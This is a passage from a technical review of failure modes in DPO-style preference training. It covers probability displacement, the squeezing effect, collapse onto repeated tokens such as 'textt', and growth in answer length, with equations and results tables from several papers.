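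N-DPO produced better models than DPO, even though the chosen answers lost more log-probability under N-DPO. The average drop per token was 0.48 nats under N-DPO and 0.30 under DPO in Mistral, and 0.38 and 0.16 in OLMo. These results show that protecting the chosen answers isn't what makes a model better. N-DPO's learning rate was about three times as high, which may account for the larger drops.

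The two methods designed to keep chosen answers likely, DPO with an NLL term and DPO-Positive, scored lower than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models. Poor tuning may explain some of this gap, since Llama trained with the NLL term ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. On the general benchmarks, DPO-Positive produced gains for all three models.

Displacement can help when the dataset's answers are weaker than the model's own, as in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment. Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. A mathematics problem may have one correct result, so almost any probability that a correct solution loses goes to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues interpret the declines that several groups had seen on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks after DPO as a result of this. They also found catastrophic displacement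 in models trained to refuse unsafe requests. Pairs of near-identical solutions, such as those that concerned Pal and colleagues, combine both risks because the gradients overlap heavily and there are few good alternatives to receive the lost probability.

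## Llama-2 repeating one token: how generation collapses

In the worst case, called generation collapse, a single token receives most of the probability that answers lose during preference training, and the model repeats that token until it reaches its length limit. By 2024, developers had seen milder repetition after DPO. They attributed it either to contradictory training signals on tokens that appear in both the preferred and rejected answers, or to a side effect of making already unlikely answers even less likely.

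### Repeated endings and abrupt stops in Llama 3

Meta trained its Llama 3 models in six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, with β = 0.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO could make a model repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly. Meta suspected the formatting tokens, the special markers that open or end a message. Chosen and rejected answers both contain these tokens, which creates the same conflict as shared words do. The end marker matters more than most words because the model keeps generating if the marker's probability is too low and stops too soon if it is too high.

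Meta left the formatting tokens in both answers out of the DPO loss and added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2 to keep the chosen answers and their formatting likely. Its report presents its explanation as a hypothesis and gives no figures for the effect of either change. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes the same masking and the same weight, and calls the NLL term crucial for performance.

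### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the probability that disappears when chosen and rejected answers both become less likely. Their answer follows from how a softmax reacts when training lowers one token. Suppose a training step of size η could change the logits directly. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token $y^-$ would change the logit of each token $i$ by

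$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\big(\pi_i-\mathbb{1}[i=y^-]\big),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the token that was already the favourite rises most. An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the result for η = 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
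|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

A gains ten percentage points, nearly all from B and C, since D had only 1% to lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over the alternatives. Rejected answers from another model usually resemble D, because the trained model would seldom write them, while its own answers are more like A. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason on-policy data often works better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis for models that process images, and blames "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

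To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During eight epochs of DPO, every kind lost probability, including rephrasings and answers to other questions. They also added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers. The average total rose from -113 to -63 nats, which showed that the lost probability had moved to tokens the model already rated highest.

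The proposed remedy is to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins by running SFT on them as well as on the chosen answers. The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, its answers won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline's answers when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that a more peaked distribution could also explain repetition, but didn't measure it. Razin and colleagues dispute that the squeezing effect explains why chosen answers lose probability. Under the squeezing effect, a collapsing model should also repeat something it already favoured, which Llama-2 did not do.

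### Llama-2 and "textt"

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B to rank decisions for a driving agent. Each of the 5,383 training items was a list of four answers, ordered by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to lists:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\frac{\exp(\beta s_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{4}\exp(\beta s_j)},$$

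where $s_k$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer ranked $k$-th. The loss has no reference model. With two answers instead of four it becomes SimPO without the target margin γ. The main difference from SimPO is β, which was 0.12 for most lists. That is close to DPO's usual value but about twenty times smaller than SimPO's.

After 504 training steps, or three passes over the data, the model scored the best answer highest in 99.5% of 600 held-out lists. Yet 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated "textt", a token that the original model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary.

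Li and colleagues also added up the probability that tokens had lost relative to the original model at each position of a rejected answer, and checked which tokens had gained it. The token "textt" alone received 89% of the lost probability.

They repeated the training on 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most were base models (pre-trained models that haven't gone through SFT), but the set also included Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve of these settled on a single token, such as "contador" for OLMo-2-7B, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the three that didn't collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B trained for the full six-fold budget.

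The count of fourteen is broad because it includes any run in which one token takes most of the lost probability or most samples are degenerate. In eleven of these runs, most samples were visibly broken. In the other three, the share of visibly broken samples ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 21% for OLMo-2-7B. A dominant token can be absent from the visible samples if it takes over only after the point where the answer normally ends.

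### A shift that both answers share

Li and colleagues compared the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it predicts each next token, before and after training. They split the change at position $t$ into two parts:

$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=\bar b+r_t.$$

The common-mode offset $\bar b$ is the average change over all positions of a set of rejected answers, and $r_t$ is the remaining change at position $t$. In the six runs checked, offsets computed from individual answers pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine above 0.97 to their mean, so they did not cancel out when averaged. The offsets of chosen and rejected answers were also nearly parallel, with cosines from 0.83 to 0.996.

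Adding $\bar b$ at every position changes the logit of token $v$ by $\langle W_v,\bar b\rangle$, where $W_v$ is the token's unembedding. If this change is far larger for one token than for the rest, that token gains probability whatever the prompt. Li and colleagues call such a token a vocabulary well.

This collapse barely affects the ranking loss. Once "textt" takes nearly all the probability at every position, every real word becomes less likely by a similar amount, in good and bad answers alike. When Li and colleagues added the offset from the driving run to the original Llama-2, the average log-probability per token fell by 65.1 nats for chosen answers and 65.2 for rejected ones. Across four collapsing runs, the offset lowered both averages by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3.

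It is less clear why the offset grows when it does so little for the margin. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers also produced an offset, with a norm of 56 compared with 92 in the "textt" run, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. So a shared shift is a normal by-product of fine-tuning, and the ranking loss determines its direction.

Whether a well forms depends on how the offset compares with the model's original preferences. The base gap $m_t$ is the lead, in nats, that the original model gives its favourite token over the future well token. The gain $g_t$ is the advantage that the offset adds to the well token. Their ratio is the dose:

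$$D_t=\frac{g_t}{m_t}.$$

Suppose the original model's top token leads the well token by 20 nats and the full offset adds 50 nats to the well token, a dose of 50/20 = 2.5. At half strength, the offset adds 25 nats. The dose is then 1.25, and the well token becomes about 150 times as likely as the original top token. At a quarter strength, the dose is 0.625, and the well token is still about 1,800 times less likely. When Li and colleagues scaled a real offset, a quarter of it had no visible effect, and half of it put the well token on top almost everywhere. This sharp threshold helps explain why the takeover takes only 100 to 300 training steps.

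With the offset alone, a dose above one produces a well by definition, so the informative test is on fully trained models, where $r_t$ also acts. In 510 training snapshots, the well token never led at more than half of positions while the median dose was below one. A higher dose doesn't guarantee collapse, though. For example, Llama-3.2-3B reached a dose of 2.75 for the token "e", but "e" led at only 29% of positions.

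Generation is most likely to collapse onto rare tokens with long unembeddings, because the same offset changes their logits more. Most of the single-token wells in the driving runs were of this kind. In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest unembeddings belong to common word fragments, which may be why the model didn't collapse this way. But generation can also collapse onto an ordinary token, as Llama-2 did with "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

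In the original models, the log-probabilities of the future well tokens were typically 17 to 39 nats below that of the most likely token. A gap of 17 nats already makes a token about 24 million times less likely. The squeezing effect shifts probability toward tokens that are already likely, so it can't explain the rise of these well tokens.

### Keeping, hiding, adding and removing the offset

The measurements so far show that the offset accompanies collapse. Li and colleagues intervened on the offset in four ways to test whether it causes collapse.

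They added each part of the change separately to the original model's hidden embeddings. With only $\bar b$, the "well" token ranked first at nearly every position, more often than in the trained model itself. With only $r_t$, it rarely ranked first.

During training, they subtracted the current offset from the hidden embeddings of rejected answers before scoring them, and treated the subtracted vector as a constant. Shifting all the embeddings towards one token then no longer lowered the rejected answers' scores. The offset vector was still nearly as long as before, but it turned away from the vocabulary and no well appeared. This suggests that the offset's harmful direction comes from the pressure to make rejected answers less likely.

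Adding the learned offset to an untrained copy of Llama-2 made it repeat the well token on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect. Adding the offset without the part that pointed at the well token made the model repeat a different token.

Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the collapsed model's logits during generation reduced the share of degenerate texts from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Subtracting all of it left 7% degenerate. Correcting only the logit of "textt" left 22%, because a rare Cyrillic token took its place. With the offset subtracted, the model wrote normal text but did not follow the driving task's answer format, which it had never learned. Although it ranked answers with near-perfect accuracy, it had not learned to generate the ones it ranked first.

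These tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the well, but they cover few settings. Li and colleagues tested hiding the offset mainly on the Llama-2 driving run and repeated only their main configurations with other random seeds.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

The "textt" run used an unusual loss, so it doesn't show whether standard methods collapse in the same way. Li and colleagues compared several standard methods on UltraFeedback pairs by their "demand", the gap per token between chosen and rejected answers beyond which the loss has almost no gradient. They set the cutoff at a scaled margin of 5, where the gradient weight of a logistic loss has fallen to about 1% of its starting value.

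For the per-token ranking loss, β times the gap must reach 5, so at β = 0.12 the required gap is 5 / 0.12, or about 42 nats per token. SimPO adds a target margin, γ, to the 5, so with β = 2.5 and γ = 1 the required gap is (5 + 1) / 2.5 = 2.4 nats. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so the required gap is spread over the whole answer. With β = 0.1 and answers of 182 tokens, the average in this dataset, it is 5 / (0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. Only the per-token loss requires a gap larger than the median base gap in these runs, which was 17.5 nats.

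Results are for Llama-2-7B unless the table names another model. The last column is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Loss and starting point | Demand (nats per token) | Training budget | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1× | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
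| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 1× | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 1× | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 3× | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 | 3× | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 1× | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 3× | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 1× | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
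| DPO | 0.3 | 3× | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times the training. Its offset stayed short and favoured no particular token. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss changed almost nothing, so the reference model doesn't explain the difference. The per-token loss with a reference model amounts to length-normalized DPO with β = 0.12. A developer who switches from DPO to a length-normalized version and leaves β at 0.1 could therefore see the same collapse, because the switch raises the demand from 0.3 to 50 nats per token.

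But demand is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues also lowered DPO's β as far as 0.0003, where the demand is about 92 nats per token, more than twice that of the collapsing loss, and the dose still never passed one. Summing log-probabilities must therefore protect DPO in some further way that demand does not account for.

Almost all of these UltraFeedback runs also skipped SFT. The only exceptions used SimPO with its developers' settings and SFT checkpoint, and no well formed in them. Li and colleagues doubt that SFT gives lasting protection, because it widened the base gaps of likely well tokens by at most 22%. When they transplanted the offset from a collapsed SimPO run, the dose was 1.12 in the SFT model and 1.27 in the base model. On the driving lists, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct collapsed under the per-token loss within the original training budget, even though it had already gone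 through SFT. The figure of 14 out of 17 describes models trained with a small β and a length-normalized score, most of them without SFT, so it does not estimate how often DPO fails in practice.

### Damage without repetition

In SimPO's first row of the table, where the dose was 0.29, the samples had turned into strings of unrelated words. The reward model scored the untrained model's answer higher on 93% of prompts. Counting repetition alone would miss this failure, since fewer than 1% of samples were degenerate by that measure. Li and colleagues call this kind of failure diffuse degradation, because the lost probability spreads thinly over much of the vocabulary instead of collecting on one token.

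Li and colleagues detected diffuse degradation by measuring the new samples' likelihood under the original model. The negative log-likelihood was 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token for text from the SimPO models, against about 0.6 for text from a base model with only SimPO's offset added. This comparison also shows that the offset isn't responsible for the degradation. The model with the transplanted offset wrote mostly normal text, and its failures were ordinary loops. Li and colleagues have no comparable causal account of diffuse degradation.

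Starting from the SFT model delayed the damage. After the shorter run, the reward model scored SimPO's answers higher on 63% of prompts. After three times as much training, it scored them higher on only 34%, and the samples' negative log-likelihood under the SFT model had risen from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. The longer run made nine passes over fewer than 16,000 pairs, far more than in SimPO's own recipe, so some decline is unsurprising.

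### Which remedies removed the well

Protecting the chosen answer's probability is an obvious defence to try. Li and colleagues added three methods that do this to the ranking loss on the driving lists and trained Llama-2 for 1,512 steps. They compared these methods with their own remedy, offset control. It prevents the offset from affecting the ranking loss and penalizes either the offset's length or the largest change it makes to any token's logit. In this experiment, offset control also included an NLL term.

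| Addition to the ranking loss | Share of lost probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| NLL term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO's penalty | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive's penalty | 81% | 24% |
| NLL term and offset control | 20% | 6–12% |

Only offset control removed the well. With it, the token that gained the most probability was an ordinary one. It also worked on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with little loss of ranking accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested it on two OLMo models with six times the original training, and it was less reliable. The lost probability moved to punctuation, early endings or groups of related words, and adding a penalty on $r_t$ fixed the problem in only one of the two models.

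The table is less favourable to offset control if one looks at the samples, because the NLL term alone left the fewest degenerate ones. Li and colleagues explain that with an NLL term, the well can move past the end of the desired answer, where the term doesn't apply. A user might never see the well there unless the model fails to stop.

The NLL term also accounts for much of the answers' quality. On UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the base model's on 64% of prompts with the NLL term alone and on 65% with offset control added. Without an NLL term, hiding the offset and penalizing its largest logit change gave 17%. Plain DPO reached 66 to 68%.

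For training on pairs, DPO at its usual settings is the simpler way to avoid a well. The case for offset control is stronger when developers want ranked lists. On unseen driving lists, models trained on all four answers ordered the rejected ones correctly 82 to 92% of the time, compared with 17 to 27% for models trained on pairs.

### When ordinary DPO increases repetition

DPO can cause milder repetition without a collapse. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that plays the therapist in Chinese dialogues with autistic children. The model tended to go along with a child's wrong answers, so they built 912 preference pairs in which the chosen reply corrected the child and the rejected one didn't. An AI model wrote one reply in each pair by editing the other as little as possible.

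In an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, DPO raised the share of test replies without the main fault from 58% to 87%. But the share of repeated four-token sequences also rose, from 0.98% to 4.13%, and the average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens. The model also became less likely to end its reply where the reference reply ended. Training with SimPO on the same pairs reduced repetition to 0.36%.

Lai and colleagues attribute the repetition to the text that the two replies share, much as Meta did. Their method, TD-DPO, doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected reply that differ from the preferred one and halves the weight of those that are shared. Repetition fell to 0.33%, and 92% of replies avoided the fault. A simpler version of DPO that ignores shared tokens in both replies had a repetition rate of 0.45%. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the Llama 3 report provides, because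 it comes from comparing training with and without the shared tokens.

DPO's repetition rate rose slightly, to 4.57%, when Lai and colleagues dropped the instruction to edit as little as possible. This fits the explanation less well, because the resulting pairs should share less text. The chosen replies were also longer than the rejected ones, averaging 16.3 characters against 12.8, which may have encouraged longer output.

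### Using DPO against repetition

DPO can also reduce repetition if the rejected answers are repetitive. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, trained models to transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes get stuck in a loop on a difficult page and run to the output limit, which is slow and expensive. After SFT, four of their models transcribed the same pages, and a larger model scored the results. The researchers built 49,170 preference pairs from these outputs and the reference transcriptions, and kept looping outputs as rejected answers wherever they could.

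They then measured the share of test pages on which a model both hit the output limit and repeated itself. The second and third columns give this share, and the last two give transcription quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Loops after SFT | Loops after DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.01% | 0.40% | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 1.61% | 0.20% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
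| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.61% | 1.01% | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.23% | 1.41% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.13% | 4.03% | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The most striking relative improvement, for Nanonets, was a drop from eight looping pages to one in a test set of 496. Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is firmer evidence because it involves more pages. All five models improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cardoso and colleagues did not train a comparison model on pairs without loops, so it is unclear how much the choice of rejected answers contributed. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) had already reported a similar effect in chat models. On prompts that tended to cause loops, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 29-billion-parameter model both repeated themselves significantly less often after DPO.

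Ren and Sutherland's analysis suggests why this can work. A model that falls into a loop gives the looping text a high probability, like token A in the four-token example. Lowering that probability spreads it over the alternatives, but lowering the probability of text the model would never write makes its most likely outputs even more likely.

The treatment can also do harm. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a length-normalized version of DPO with an NLL term reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's share of repetitive or unfinished outputs from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. Another run, on only 218 pairs, made repetition worse. Its ranking accuracy was 37.5%, so it had not learned to prefer the clean answers.

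## Olmo 3 and the length of answers

A model can become long-winded after preference training without repeating itself. Its answers stay fluent but contain far more words than they need, so they take longer to read and cost more to produce. Developers can mistake this fault for progress because the people and models that judge answers tend to favour long ones.

The Allen Institute for AI ran into this problem with Olmo 3 Instruct, a chat model that answers without first writing out its reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the model's preference data, why the model's answers grew longer, and how the team limited that growth.

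### Strong answers against weak ones

The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs. For some of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing the two. This method, called delta learning, is based on the assumption that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one.

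In their talk *Research in the Wild*, Olmo 3 developers Geng and Lambert (2026) illustrate the idea with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored about the same, lowered its score to 70.3%. DPO with those answers as chosen and a 1-billion-parameter model's answers as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

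For a second group of pairs, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The first version of this pipeline produced data no better than that used for the previous Olmo model. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the answering models had all become too good, which left little contrast within a pair. They then always included weak models among the candidates and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7B model.

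| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, first version | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs, weak models added | 56.3 |
| Judged pairs, worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Strong-against-weak pairs | 57.6 |
| Both kinds together | 60.4 |

A further 10,000 pairs came from conversations with several turns, where the two versions differed only in the last reply.

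### The 100-token filter

Both ways of building pairs favour long answers. Larger models write more than smaller ones, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the strong-against-weak pairs. Models trained on such data wrote much longer answers.

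Ettinger and colleagues responded by limiting the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. They did not limit it in the other subsets, since longer answers help with reasoning tasks. They tried several cutoffs and also varied the amount of data, because some benchmark scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

The filter made answers substantially shorter and lowered scores on MATH and AIME, two benchmarks of competition mathematics. In informal trials, however, the developers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers, and they chose it despite its lower scores.

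After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better than one that had started from a higher-scoring DPO model without length control. It also improved more steadily, and the other model showed signs of instability earlier. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that limiting answer length during reinforcement learning, to 8,000 tokens for the 7B model, favours a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work. The released 7B model's accuracy on MATH rose from 65.1% after SFT to 79.6% after DPO and 87.3% after reinforcement learning.

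The comparison with unfiltered data is qualitative, so it doesn't show by how many points the filter lowered or later raised scores. The two DPO models may also have differed in more than length.

Geng and Lambert report another symptom, which is that models in development did better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to make up more facts in conversation. They traced this to length bias but don't explain the connection. One possibility is that a benchmark often checks a single fact, while a long answer makes many claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with fifteen has only a 46% chance.

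### A four-token gap and answers twice as long

The obvious explanation for longer answers is a length bias in the preference data, but DPO can lengthen answers considerably even when that bias is small. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two human-labelled datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, while the averages were 37.9 and 35.2 in the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

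On the dialogues, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training increased only answer length and the KL divergence from the reference model.

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives

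$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

The plus sign is correct, even though it means that a longer chosen answer lowers the loss. The lengths are fixed, so training can't reduce the loss through this term. When the chosen answer is longer, the term reduces how much the model learns from the pair, as if length had already explained part of the preference. At α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 inside σ, which lowers the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

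The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. A high β also shortens answers, but it results in lower win rates. When Park and colleagues compared runs with similar answer lengths, those with a low β and a penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on the dialogues, and nearly 15% higher on the summaries, than those with β = 0.5 and no penalty. The penalized models had also moved further from the reference model, so a model can change a lot without becoming verbose.

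To find out why such a small bias had such a large effect, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but on answers the trained models wrote, length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance. They conclude that the learned reward favours length outside the training data and that the policy exploits this.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeated the analysis on several model sizes with the regression

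$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\hat\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the fitted increase per token and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Length explained much more of the variance for a 1-billion-parameter model than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when training held the policy closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that models with little capacity, or little room to move, rely on simple features such as length. The length penalty did not stop answer quality from declining in runs that moved far from the reference.

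Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic, though. When a policy writes its own answer, the expected value of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The implicit reward of the policy's own text therefore tends to grow with each token, whatever its content. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer gains 5 nats and a 200-token answer gains 10. The dataset's answers don't show this pattern because the policy didn't write them. So the regressions are weak evidence that training taught the model to prefer long answers.

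### Whether the summed log-probability is to blame

Another possible cause is the loss itself. DPO sums log-probabilities over all of an answer's tokens, so a difference in length can produce a margin by itself. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nat in a chosen answer of 600 tokens and a rejected one of 100, then at β = 0.1 the implicit rewards rise by 0.6 and 0.1. The margin grows by 0.5, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. With per-token averages, the margin would not change. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* therefore presents SimPO's averaging as a direct remedy for verbosity.

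Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a more formal argument. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}.$$

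Long answers have much lower probabilities than short ones, so the ratio is large when the chosen answer is longer. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO then concentrates on making the chosen answer more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, they infer that DPO mostly suppresses it, which does little to make the chosen answer more likely.

This argument has a gap because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by the probability of its answer, which cancels the ratio. The DPO gradient therefore gives the log-probabilities of both answers the same weight, whatever their lengths. A long answer still has more influence, but only because it contributes more tokens to the sum.

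Their method, LD-DPO, may work all the same. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer, $\ell$, and discounts the rest of the longer answer by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\le\ell}\log p_i+\alpha\sum_{i>\ell}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 ignores the excess altogether.

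Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and compared several methods. One of these, SamPO, scores both answers on the same number of sampled tokens (*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, 2024). The table gives average answer lengths, in tokens, on AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
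|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B after SFT | 220 | 266 | 246 | 259 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 484 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 167 | 235 | 194 | 200 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 368 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B after SFT | 173 | 204 | 181 | 187 | 168 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 399 | 365 | 356 |

DPO made answers 8 to 41% longer. SimPO, which averages over tokens, made them 4 to 16% longer. Averaging may therefore reduce the growth, but it doesn't prevent it. SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

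LD-DPO had the best length-corrected win rate in all six cases, although it led SimPO by only 0.06 points on the Qwen2 SFT model. It also had an advantage in tuning, because Liu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.0 for LD-DPO but report only one setting each for SimPO and R-DPO. The best α was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Since both values are above 0, they suggest that the extra text in longer answers carries some useful information about quality.

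One experiment by Liu and colleagues fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which only the number of extra tokens matters. In that version, long rejected answers should teach a model to be brief, so discounting their extra tokens should make its answers longer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, applying the discount only to rejected answers shortened the model's answers by 42 tokens, about the same as the 41 tokens from applying it only to chosen answers. Liu and colleagues think the discount redirects training towards the shorter chosen answer.

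Olmo 3 provides a stronger reason to doubt that the sum is the main cause, because its developers used length-normalized DPO. They took the loss from an earlier project, *Tulu 3* (2024), where it improved on the starting model overall and the other two candidates, DPO and SimPO, did not. Answers still grew longer until the developers filtered the data, so models can become verbose without a summed loss.

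They set β to 5, fifty times DPO's usual value. By Li and colleagues' measure of demand, this requires a gap of 1 nat per token, far below the 42 nats in the run that collapsed onto "textt". The SamPO team had also seen SimPO collapse when they trained it for three epochs at β = 0.1.

A summed loss may not be sufficient for verbosity either. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, use three answers per prompt and sum the log-probabilities without a reference model:

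$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(S_w-S_l)\big)-\alpha\,S_{\text{gold}}.$$

Here $S_w$, $S_l$ and $S_{\text{gold}}$ are the summed log-probabilities of the chosen answer, the rejected answer and a third answer that is better than both. They report better results than existing methods without a substantial increase in length. They accept that summation promotes longer answers but argue that a well-fitted model doesn't depend on it. The last term of their loss is an SFT loss that also pulls the model towards the length of the best answer, so the loss isn't a clean test.

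### How much the labels contribute

One direct test of the data explanation is to add biased labels. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on versions of UltraFeedback in which 30% or 50% of the pairs marked a much longer answer as the better one. Raising the share from 30% to 50% increased the average answer length from 407 to 418 tokens with DPO, and from 372 to 426 with IPO. Both increases fit the explanation, but DPO's is small for such a large change in the data, and the test used only 150 prompts.

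Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi took the opposite approach and tried to remove the bias of real annotators. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 people. They changed the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\theta\,\Delta\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if the chosen answer is the long one, -1 if the rejected answer is, and 0 if neither is. An answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training adjusts θ, the annotators' bias towards long answers, along with the model. A second version of the method estimates a separate θ for each annotator, with much the same result.

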